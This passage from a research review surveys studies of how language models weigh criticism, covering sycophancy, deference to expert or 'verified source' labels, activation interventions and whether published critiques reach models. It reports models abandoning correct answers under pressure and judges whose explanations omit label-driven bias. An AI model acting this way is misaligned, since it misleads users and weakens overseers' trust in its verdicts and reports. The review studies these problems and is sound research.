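The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. With two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, moving 2.6 times as far would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37% and reverse its answer. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 96%. It often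 switched even when the adviser was right only half the time.

When the first answer was visible, Gemma's attachment to it and its overreaction to opposing advice partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, its confidence in that answer was on average 9 points higher than Bayes' rule implied, compared with 30 points lower when the answer was hidden. Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see it, but its confidence was closer to the ideal. A low reversal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has given criticism too little weight.

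### Defence of its own writing

If models are attached to their own answers, they might also defend their own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using drafts that broke an explicit instruction, such as to write everything in capitals or to include a certain word. For each draft, they found a small edit and used a computer program to confirm that it fixed the fault without breaking any other instruction. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model accepted or rejected it in a new one.

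Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference points against the idea that models defend their own work, but is not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writing model to 2.7 points more). An earlier round with 27 drafts found no difference.

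These figures make the comparison look more exact than it is. Each author's rejection rate was between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the rates for the models compared with them ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Some authors may look open to correction only because a model with a high rejection rate judged the same drafts. The study also covers only faults that a program can detect. Guey and Bougault note that models' preference for their own text is best documented in judgments of overall quality, which the study did not test.

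Authors accepted about 85% of the valid edits to their own drafts, so they did not generally resist sound criticism. They could check a specific edit by reading it, while the solvers in *Feedback Friction* had to work out the correction from an explanation. When authors rejected an edit, they nearly always claimed it had a flaw, such as spoiling the rhyme scheme of a limerick. Some of these complaints may have been fair, since the program checked only the listed instructions.

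### Lowering a score

Judges could also find it harder to lower a score than to raise it, which would matter for a critic because its objections usually call for a lower score. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 papers in allied health professions that a British university was assessing internally. Specialists had already rated each paper from 1 to 4. The models wrote one review without help and another after receiving the specialists' score. They were given no reasons for the score, so the experiment tests the effect of a hint more than that of a critique.

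The hint raised accuracy in every setting that Preiss and Yang selected for comparison. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, matched the specialists on 63.9% of papers without the hint and 84.4% with it. The models did not just copy the score they were given, since in a separate test that used every possible guide score, their final score matched it only 32% of the time.

In the main analysis, which used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, guidance corrected 31 of the 68 scores that were too low and 38 of the 82 that were too high, about 46% of each. Another two of the low scores and seven of the high ones apparently moved past the correct value. High scores were therefore at least as likely to come down as low scores were to go up.

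The reasons in the reviews were less balanced. The model's reviews covered over three-quarters of the strengths the specialists had listed for papers it had first scored too low, but less than a quarter of the weaknesses they had listed for papers it had first scored too high. This was true whether or not guidance had corrected the score, so the model often lowered a score without finding the specialists' reasons for a lower one. Another model measured the coverage, and Preiss and Yang have not yet checked its measurements against expert coding.

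Other evidence on the direction of score changes is mixed. Wang and colleagues' AI reviewers never lowered a score after a rebuttal, but authors write rebuttals to raise scores. In *Jagged Judges*, the direction of the changes depended on the answer scale. Models do not seem to find it generally difficult to lower scores, though they may overlook some of the best reasons to do so.

### Training against sycophancy

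Developers who train models not to give in to users may also teach them to dismiss users who are right. Some direct evidence supports this, mostly from older and smaller models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly, with a simulated user suggesting the correct answer while admitting to being unsure. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted the correction in only 27.4–46.7% of cases. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards useful reasoning, accepted it in 64.8–79.6%. The user's stated doubt gave the models some reason for caution, so they might have accepted a confident and well-argued correction more often.

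*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already argued that models should be trained both to resist persuasion and to accept it. It compared models trained only to resist, models trained only to accept and models trained on a mixture. Training in resistance made models less likely to adopt misinformation or flip their answers under pressure. But real conversations also contain good arguments, so a model that only resists will miss valid corrections.

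Evidence from newer models is less direct. Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. For suggestions from sources described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5's low rate includes many missed corrections. Because the two models differ in many ways, the comparison cannot show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 less responsive.

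Changes to a single model had the same double effect. Instructions that mentioned only resisting the user's opinion also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. In two small open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 parameters that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works. Neither method involved further training, and none of these studies trained a current leading model against sycophancy and then measured its response to sound criticism. The evidence that such training makes models resist sound criticism is therefore suggestive at best.

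### How both views can be true of the same model

A model can hold its answers firmly in one setting and drop them easily in another. Yao and colleagues measured a model's firmness by its *lead*, the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The *push* is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead, and the model can adopt the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the alternative 5% has a lead of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A push of 2 would not change its answer, though it would cut the odds in that answer's favour from 19:1 to about 2.6:1. The same push would change the answer of a model that started at 70% and 30%, because its lead is only about 0.8.

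Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times larger, usually with much smaller gains in accuracy. A larger lead protects wrong answers from correction as much as it protects right ones from bad suggestions, which fits the view that models resist sound criticism. But post-training also made the models more likely to give up an answer they had already stated. When the words "I think the answer is" and a wrong option came before the question, post-trained models adopted that option on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. This rose to 61–100% when the same words came as a reply to the model's answer. These were small open-weight models that answered with a single letter, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

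Abandoning an answer is also easier than finding a better one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a model that its answers to chemistry questions were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The wrong answers alone would therefore suggest that the model cannot take correction, even though it gave up correct answers too easily. The message gave no hint about the right answer, so the low rate of correction partly reflects the difficulty of the questions. The high acceptance of ready-made edits suggests that a critic that offers a specific replacement should do better.

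The remaining conflict is that models in the city experiment kept their answers more often when they could see those answers, while Yao and colleagues' models gave way more often after they had answered. The studies used different models and questions, and the disagreement also came from different sources. In the city experiment, another language model with a stated accuracy gave the opposing answer, and the models were told that changing was optional. In Yao and colleagues' study, a user contradicted the models.

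## The view that source and setting matter more than content

The same objection may change a model's verdict when it seems to come from an expert and have no effect when it seems to come from another model. Its place in the conversation may matter too. On this view, a panel's reactions are weak evidence of an objection's quality, because a different label or position could have produced different reactions. The view also most directly explains why a critic known to be an LLM may have little effect: models give its comments less weight than the same comments from a person with credentials.

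Most of the evidence comes from experiments that keep the suggested answer fixed and change only its supposed source. This isolates the effect of the supposed source, but many of these experiments include no arguments, so they don't show how much it matters when a model also has reasons to consider.

### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared human and AI sources directly in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*. They gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 300 yes/no questions from each of three datasets, BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgment). They also wrote in the prompt that the user had asked one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or LLMs, who had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever the source.

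When nine sources gave a wrong answer, the models followed experts on 36.5% of BoolQ questions, 39.0% of StrategyQA questions and 63.9% of ETHICS questions. They followed other LLMs on 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%, and followed friends at rates within two percentage points of those for other LLMs.

Even the lower figures overstate the influence of other LLMs, because on a yes/no question, a model that is wrong on its own gives the same answer as the mistaken sources. Without any sources, the four models got 10–12% of BoolQ questions wrong, so nine unanimous LLMs added only about five points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25. On ETHICS, the models' own error rates ranged from 13% to 38%, so much of the apparent deference there may be ordinary error.

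However, a model's confidence can change even when its verdict does not. For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Nine mistaken LLMs shifted the log-odds toward their answer by 3.70 on average, compared with 7.97 for experts and 2.31 for friends. A shift of 3.70 multiplies the odds by about 40, so the other LLMs affected this model substantially, and a count of reversed verdicts would miss most of that effect.

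In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj told models that a human had given one answer and an LLM had given the opposite one. The LLM had less influence than an expert but more than a friend. When a model changed the answer it had given without any sources, it moved toward the expert's answer in 81–95% of cases, depending on the dataset, but toward the friend's in only 28–40%. The remaining changes were toward the LLM's answer.

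The difference between friends and LLMs is less secure than the advantage of experts. When a friend and an LLM disagreed, the models changed about 4% of their answers on BoolQ and on StrategyQA, or roughly 100 out of 2,400 on each. The first experiment also found no reliable difference between friends and LLMs. Neither experiment suggests that "LLM" is an especially damaging label. The models responded mainly to the claim of expertise, which both friends and LLM critics lack.

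None of these sources gave a reason for its answer, so the models could judge them only by their type and number. But a critic's comment contains an argument that a judge can check. The label also doesn't always prevent influence. In Kumaran and colleagues' city experiment, Gemma often followed a supposed language model whose stated accuracy was no better than chance.

### Rank and authorship

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, and added a line stating which answer a person favoured. The person had one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician.

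Endorsements generally had more influence when the endorser ranked higher. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly without help. A physician's endorsement raised its accuracy by 38.1 points when the endorsed answer was right and lowered it by 35.6 points when it was wrong. A first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, but the student's endorsement of the correct answer lowered it by 12.7 points. Two of Google's Gemma models also lost 8–9 points when the student endorsed the correct answer. An endorsement from a low-ranked source may therefore make a model less likely to choose the answer.

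Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others. But they took each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so none of the models could write out their reasoning first. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use. Several models also scored close to 25% on some datasets, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and following advice is reasonable when the alternative is guessing.

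Other studies label the text under review instead of an adviser. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the displayed author affected the scores of identical research proposals, while the actual author had no significant effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that AI evaluators of literary style, like human ones, favoured text labelled as human-written, even when the other label credited "an award-winning AI". Judges must also assess the quality of a critique, so they might discount an objection labelled as AI-written in the same way, though neither study tested objections.

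Judges' explanations are unlikely to reveal such effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swapped the labels on the two answers in each pair. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 points, and swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7. Answers labelled as an LLM's ranked below those labelled "human" but above those labelled "unknown". In a similar test with dates, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points toward the answer labelled as recent, with no acknowledgement of the date in its explanations.

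The effect of a label can also depend on what else the model has read. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) showed models answers from other models before asking them a question. When all the answers were false, an authority label raised the average estimated probability that the model endorsed a falsehood from 0.255 to 0.397. When the answers were mixed or all correct, the label made almost no difference.

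### Deference to a source and agreement with a user

An assistant may learn to resist a user's unsupported claims but still accept the same claims from a supposed reference work. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with two kinds of endorsement for a wrong answer. One was a note attributing the answer to "the verified source", and the other was a user claiming to be a domain expert who was fairly sure of it.

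The note reversed 45–88% of the answers that seven of the models had otherwise got right, but only 0.6% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's. The user's claim usually had less effect. GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers rose 34.5 points after the note but fell 3.1 points after the user's claim, while Grok-4.20's rose 79.6 points after the note and only 0.8 after the claim. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both.

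The two endorsements differed in wording and position as well as in source, so these results don't show that models represent sources and users differently. Kumar and Chopra therefore intervened in the models' *activations*, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for prompts with the source's wrong answer and subtracted the average for the same prompts without it. The result is a "source direction", which summarises how the source's answer changes the activations. They found a "user direction" in the same way.

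They then removed one direction at a time while the model processed a prompt. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the operation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

This removes the part of the activations that lies along *v*. If deference to a source and agreement with a user depended on exactly the same internal process, removing either direction should reduce both by similar amounts. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often three models followed the wrong answer.

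| Model | Direction removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source and user directions mainly affected agreement with the source and the user, respectively. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. But removing the user direction did not change deference to the source. The method failed to separate the two effects in OLMo-2 and had little effect in Gemma-4, so the causal evidence comes from three models.

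Kumar and Chopra's second intervention controlled for the difference in wording between prompts, which attributed an identical claim to either a verified expert source or the user. In the same three models, they left the prompt unchanged and shifted the activations from the pattern for a source toward the pattern for a user. This removed 55–61% of the difference in how readily the models followed the two speakers. The opposite shift made the models follow the user more. These models therefore seem to represent who made a claim, and that representation affects whether they accept it.

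The source and user directions were only partly separate, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra also fitted a similar direction to notes from sources alone and added it to GPT-OSS during conversations in which a user kept repeating a false premise. At the strongest setting, the share of conversations in which the model gave in rose from 39% to 91%. They suggest that models have a general response to endorsement and a smaller component specific to the speaker. This overlap would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that instructions to resist users also made models less likely to follow reliable sources.

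Models may use the same internal representation for writing style and job titles. Mammen and colleagues computed the difference in activations between correct answers written in an expert's style and in a novice's style, with no job titles. When they subtracted this difference from the models' activations, wrong answers attributed to a physician misled the models less. A polished, technical critique might therefore gain some authority from its style even if it is labeled as an LLM's.

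### The same endorsement in different places

Kumar and Chopra also moved the wrong answer from the verified source to other parts of the prompt. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 84.9% of the time when it appeared as an inserted note, 41.0% when it appeared in a block marked as a retrieved document, and 26.8% when it appeared in the system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 98.4%, 70.3% and 75.3%, respectively. A model that finds a critique through search would receive it as a retrieved document, so experiments with inserted notes may overstate the critique's effect.

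Kim and Khashabi compared follow-up and side-by-side presentation by testing eight models on questions from five datasets. They arranged for the models' first answers to be right about half the time. Another LLM supplied the rival answer and its reasoning. In the formal follow-ups, the researchers asked the model to assess the rival case and choose a final answer. In the casual ones, they imitated an ordinary user's remarks.

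| Presentation of the rival answer | Average share of models' answers replaced by it |
|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning for both answers | 43.6% |
| Formal follow-up, full reasoning | 56.1% |
| Formal follow-up, half of the reasoning removed | 43.3% |
| Formal follow-up, answer only | 24.1% |
| Casual follow-up, "Are you sure?" with the rival answer | 53.8% |
| Casual follow-up, short remark on the point of disagreement | 48.6% |
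| Casual follow-up, flat statement of what the answer should be | 84.5% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often after a formal follow-up with full reasoning than in a side-by-side comparison, and the difference was statistically significant for five. Llama 3.3 70B adopted it 86.0% of the time after the follow-up and 56.5% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o-mini adopted it less often after the follow-up (37.6%) than in the side-by-side comparison (46.1%).

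Kim and Khashabi attribute the gap to the conversational setting, but their instructions also differed. In the side-by-side prompt, they told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while in the follow-up they asked only for a letter. The extra analysis may account for part of the gap, since *Room to Reconsider* found that the effect of pushback depends on how much a model is allowed to write before answering.

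Content mattered a great deal when the setting stayed the same. Adding full reasoning to a formal follow-up raised the adoption rate from 24.1% to 56.1%, a larger difference than that between the follow-up and the side-by-side comparison. In 319 of the cases with full reasoning, Kim and Khashabi had another model score the quality of both arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the rival argument scored 0.9 points higher when the tested model switched, and the tested model's own argument scored 2.6 points higher when it did not. The scores varied widely within each group, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view, in which content hardly matters.

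The strongest evidence for that version is the effect of tone. With no reasoning, a formal message that gave the rival answer succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a casual statement that the answer should be different. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate was 8.1% with the formal message and 83.4% with the casual one. Formality may not be the whole explanation, because a model could take "the answer should be C" as an instruction. The formal message also asked the model to assess reasoning but supplied only a letter, which may have made the message look defective.

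Models replaced wrong first answers more often than right ones under every kind of presentation, but the most influential message was not the most useful. The gap between the two rates was 24.6 points when the answers were presented side by side, 21.1 points after a formal follow-up with full reasoning and 17.1 points after the flat casual statement. Kim and Khashabi therefore advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation.

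When a fresh model reads a formal published critique alongside the original claim, the setting is closest to the side-by-side condition. The critique should therefore change fewer verdicts than a user's rebuttal would, and its effect should depend more on the reasons it gives. A critique that only states the opposite conclusion would probably change very few verdicts. But if a user pastes the critique into a conversation and insists that it is right, the setting is closer to a rebuttal, and more verdicts should change.

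The 43.6% figure does not predict the effect of such a critique, because half of the first answers were wrong by design and the model had to choose between two complete solutions. A published critique often disputes a claim without defending an alternative, and a judge can lower its rating slightly without reversing its verdict.

### When a source deserves weight

Giving more weight to a credible source is often rational. Suppose nine experts each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each expert's answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a unanimous answer multiplies them by 4⁹, or about 262,000. A model that is 90% sure of the opposite answer should switch. Real experts share training and mistakes, so the true factor would be much smaller, but it could still be large enough to justify switching.

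By this standard, the models in Bajaj and Tiganj's first experiment may have followed experts too rarely. The experts were wrong half the time, but each model saw one question at a time and so could not learn this. However, the models could check answers to BoolQ questions against the passage provided, which was a good reason to rely less on any source.

The harder test for the rational account is whether deference rises and falls with reliability. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy *r*. If the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, Bayes' rule says that the hint should shift the log-odds of the suggested answer by

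ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

The shift is zero at 25%, where the predictor does no better than chance. It is −1.8 at 5% and +4.0 at 95%, a difference of 5.9. Between the same two accuracies, the observed shift rose by only 1.5 in Qwen 3.5 and 0.4 in Gemma 4. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero.

Describing the source without numbers had similar results. A hint from the user's dog raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2, multiplying its odds by seven or more. A friend's hint had almost the same effect, and a professor's had a somewhat larger one. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" shifted the log-odds toward the suggested answer by an average of 0.44. Yet the models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong. They could use negative evidence when the prompt stated it directly,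 but largely failed to infer it from the source's accuracy or motives. These models all had 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models that might serve on a panel.

Larger models respond more sensibly to some descriptions of reliability. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026), an assistant described as an expert disagreed with a model's answer. All five models tested reversed their answers less often when told the expert might be wrong, and more often when given a track record for the expert. Grok-4.5 reversed 4.0% of its answers with the warning, 8.0% with the expert label alone and 12.0% with the track record. In a separate test, some models still reversed more answers when an argument came from a labelled expert than when the identical argument came from an anonymous source.

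These changes go in the right direction, but they may be too large or too small. The warning that an expert might be wrong contains almost no information, since this is true of any expert, yet it cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate from 7.8% to 1.4%. Kumar and Chopra compared two notes that offered no evidence. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 21% of the time when a note said that answer was "strongly suggested", and about 66% when the note attributed it to a verified source. Anyone can write "verified" in a document, so the word is informative only if someone has checked that it is true.

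A judge has the most reason to rely on a source when it cannot check the claim. If an objection to the parking essay cites a new survey of neighbouring streets, it matters whether a transport researcher or an anonymous chatbot reported the survey, because the survey might not exist. The source matters much less for the argument that residents without a parking space will leave their cars on the street, because the judge can assess that reasoning directly and an LLM having written it does not make it weaker.

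## Whether a published critique reaches the models at all

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers put the criticism in the model's prompt. A comment on a public website may never reach the model. If someone posts the objection to the parking essay and a panel's ratings stay the same, the judges may have read the objection and rejected it, or they may never have seen it. The ratings are evidence about the objection's strength or the judges' openness to criticism only if the judges read it.

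A persuasive objection that few judges read can change as many verdicts as a weak one that every judge reads. An objection that sways a fifth of its readers but reaches only one judge in ten changes 2% of all verdicts. The same 2% would change if every judge read an objection that convinced only one in 50. A small test could easily miss an effect of this size. In 50 independent conversations, the chance of seeing no reversals is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, even if the objection sways one reader in five.

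A judge's first rating may also reflect the argument already, because the point about crowded streets is common in debates about parking and probably appeared in the model's training data. Reading another version of it would then change little.

### The training route

A model cannot learn from text published after its *cut-off*, the date its training data ends. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a cut-off of 1 October 2023, so its training data contained nothing from the nine months before its release. A critique posted today can enter only the training data of later models.

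Even an early critique is outnumbered by copies of the claim it disputes. If each web page on a topic had an independent 10% chance of being in a developer's data, a claim repeated on 20 pages would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of appearing at least once, while an objection on a single page would have a 10% chance. Real collections are not random samples, and prominent pages are more likely to be included than obscure ones, but the objection is still usually less likely to appear than the claim.

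Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found this imbalance even for official corrections. peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contained about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A collection of European Union laws still had the original error in 1,989 of 2,082 passages that the EU had since corrected. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool, and a single AI model did nearly all the reading and classification.

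People can also keep repeating a claim after it has been refuted. In a separate random sample, 53% of retracted papers had been cited a year or more after their retraction. The training data of a model with a recent cut-off may therefore contain more repetitions of the claim as well as the criticism.

### What models know about retractions

A retraction is the strongest criticism a paper can receive in print, because the journal withdraws the paper and public databases record the decision. If models fail to account for retractions, they are unlikely to account for ordinary comments.

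For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) selected 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them and had corrected, replaced or expressed concern about most of the others. In September 2024, GPT-4o mini assessed the quality of each paper 30 times from its title and abstract, using a British scale from 1* to 4*. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between 3* ("internationally excellent") and 4* ("world leading").

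The cut-off explains little of this, since only eight of the papers first attracted serious concerns after it. Web search probably played no part, because Thelwall and colleagues used the model through OpenAI's API, mentioned no search tool, and contrasted their version with later ones that draw on live web pages.

The reports don't prove that the model lacked information about the retractions, because the prompt asked about quality, not whether a paper had been retracted. The scores of two other papers suggest that the model would have used this information if the prompt had included it. The database had accidentally supplied retraction notices in place of these papers' abstracts, and Thelwall and colleagues later excluded both papers. The model gave them average scores of 1.01* and 1.13*, although the lack of a normal abstract could also have lowered the scores.

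Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers endorsed the claim at least in part. The model consistently doubted only five claims, three of them about COVID-19. Criticism of those claims was probably much more common in its training data, but OpenAI may also have trained the model to be careful about public health.

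In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' estimated cut-offs. GPT-OSS-120B identified 18% as retracted, compared with 16% for Gemma 3 27B and 12% for DeepSeek R1 70B.

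These low figures still reflect some real knowledge. When Thelwall gave the models titles and abstracts from a large set of sound papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in fewer than 0.1% of their usable answers. The models also tended to recognise the same papers. All three identified 14 of the retracted papers, compared with an expected 0.5 if their answers had been unrelated, and all three missed 125. The models had evidently all learned of some of the same retractions, probably because their training data overlapped.

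The models often learned that a journal had retracted a paper without learning why. Gemma 3 correctly identified a paper on superconductivity near room temperature as retracted, but attributed the retraction to fabricated data and problems with reproducibility. The journal's notice instead described problems with the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials. A model could similarly learn that people dispute the parking essay without learning the objection about crowded streets.

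Thelwall's set of sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When given the full text of these papers, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers. Three papers are very few, but the contrast with 12–18% suggests that the models had trouble connecting a paper with its retraction, rather than treating retractions as unimportant. Thelwall thinks the training data probably included news of the retractions, but the results do not explain why the models so rarely reported it. He suggests that models may usually forget such information, or may store it in a way that seldom connects it to a title and abstract. In either case, a critique could be in the training data and still have no effect on a later verdict.

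Some models also seem to associate criticism with an author instead of a paper. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots which of 132 papers had been retracted. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by other researchers with the same surname and initial. Some of the chatbots, such as Copilot, can search the web, so the test doesn't isolate what the models learned in training.

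### The search route

Search removes the problem of the cut-off but adds several steps. The model must decide to search, the critique must appear in the results, and the model must open it. If *s* is the probability that the model searches, *f* the probability that the results then include the critique, and *o* the probability that the model opens it, the probability that the model reads it is

*s* × *f* × *o*.

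With probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, the model would read the critique in one conversation out of ten. A tool that extracts the main text of a web page may also leave out a critique posted as a comment below an essay.

Search may also favour a claim over its refutation. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that search tools select documents that resemble the query, and that a query about a hypothesis often resembles supporting papers more than reports of failed tests. For example, a search for ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, could return many early papers in its favour and miss the large multi-laboratory replication that found little support for it. Chauhan assumes that retrieval overrepresents positive evidence by a factor of 1.4, a figure informed by studies of publication bias rather than measured on a search tool.

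There is little direct evidence on how often models find and open critiques. The website beSpacific describes a test in which a team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Without a record of the pages ChatGPT opened, we can't tell whether it failed to find the retraction notices or read them and didn't use them.

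The objection to the parking essay would be more likely to reach a model if it appeared on the same page as the essay, in the text that the tool extracts. It would also be more likely to reach a model if the user asked for arguments against the essay, because the query would then resemble the objection. A user who only asks for a summary may never trigger a search that finds it.

### Public comments by AI critics

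No published experiment appears to have measured models' opinions of posts or papers after another LLM publicly critiqued them. The nearest evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum launched in early 2026 where AI agents write the posts and comments.

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, mostly using Reddit comments from before chatbots were common. They used phrases such as "that's wrong" to find replies that challenged an earlier comment. The challenged commenter returned to the discussion in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit. In Moltbook's philosophy community, 171 challenges received only two replies in total from anyone.

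The few Moltbook agents that did return often gave a substantive correction or clarification. In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues also found that notifying an agent of a criticism was not enough; the agent had to see the criticism itself. They therefore attribute the lack of correction more to the platform's design than to the models' abilities. The phrase search was less accurate on Moltbook than on Reddit, and correcting for this narrowed the gap but did not close it.

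*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts from about 5,400 Moltbook communities. Among authors whose posts received comments, 91.4% never commented in their own threads. Moltbook gives its agents a checklist, which they fetch and follow every 30 minutes by default. Adding an explicit step to the checklist changed their behaviour, while general advice had little effect. An agent whose checklist doesn't include reading replies may therefore miss even a good critique of its own post.

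Both studies measured replies, but an agent could read a comment and change its opinion without replying. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for influence on agents' later posts. After an agent commented on a post, its own posts became no more similar to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents also did not move toward the content of their more popular posts. But the study measured similarity in content and wording, not agreement. An agent that switched from supporting parking requirements to opposing them would still write about parking, so the measure could miss the change.

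Models' comments can influence other models when those models are sure to receive them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which models' ratings of conference papers moved closer together after the models read one another's reviews. Moltbook's agents may have been just as open to influence, but the forum data cannot show this without a record of what each agent read.

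### Checking whether a model saw the critique

For models that can search, the best way to check whether they read the critique is to log each query, the results and the text that the tool passed to the model. A link in the model's answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen only a short extract of the page. The logs also help to estimate roughly how much the critique affects the models that read it. If posting it raises the share of changed verdicts by two percentage points, and 10% of the judge models read it according to the logs, the effect on those models is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percentage points. This assumes that the critique had no effect on the other judges, for instance through another page that quoted it.

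It is harder to check whether a critique reached a model through training. A critique published after the model's cut-off cannot have been in its training data. To test for an earlier one, a researcher can switch off search and ask about a detail found only in that critique, such as which streets its author surveyed. The researcher should also ask about invented critiques, to see how often the model claims to recognise one that does not exist. Thelwall used sound papers as the same kind of check for retractions.

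A general objection is weak evidence that a model was exposed to the critique, because models readily produce objections without prompting from one. When Thelwall asked the same three models to look for methodological errors, they reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles. A model that mentions crowded streets may have generated that objection without any exposure to the comment. Failure to recall the critique doesn't prove the model wasn't trained on it, since training could have shifted the model's opinion slightly without leaving a detail it can repeat.

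The most direct check is to give the critique to the same models and ask again. Gracia ran a similar test with corrections to EU laws, giving five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asking which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When labels identified the original text and the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases. Their earlier errors came from missing information about which version was current, not from resistance to the corrections.

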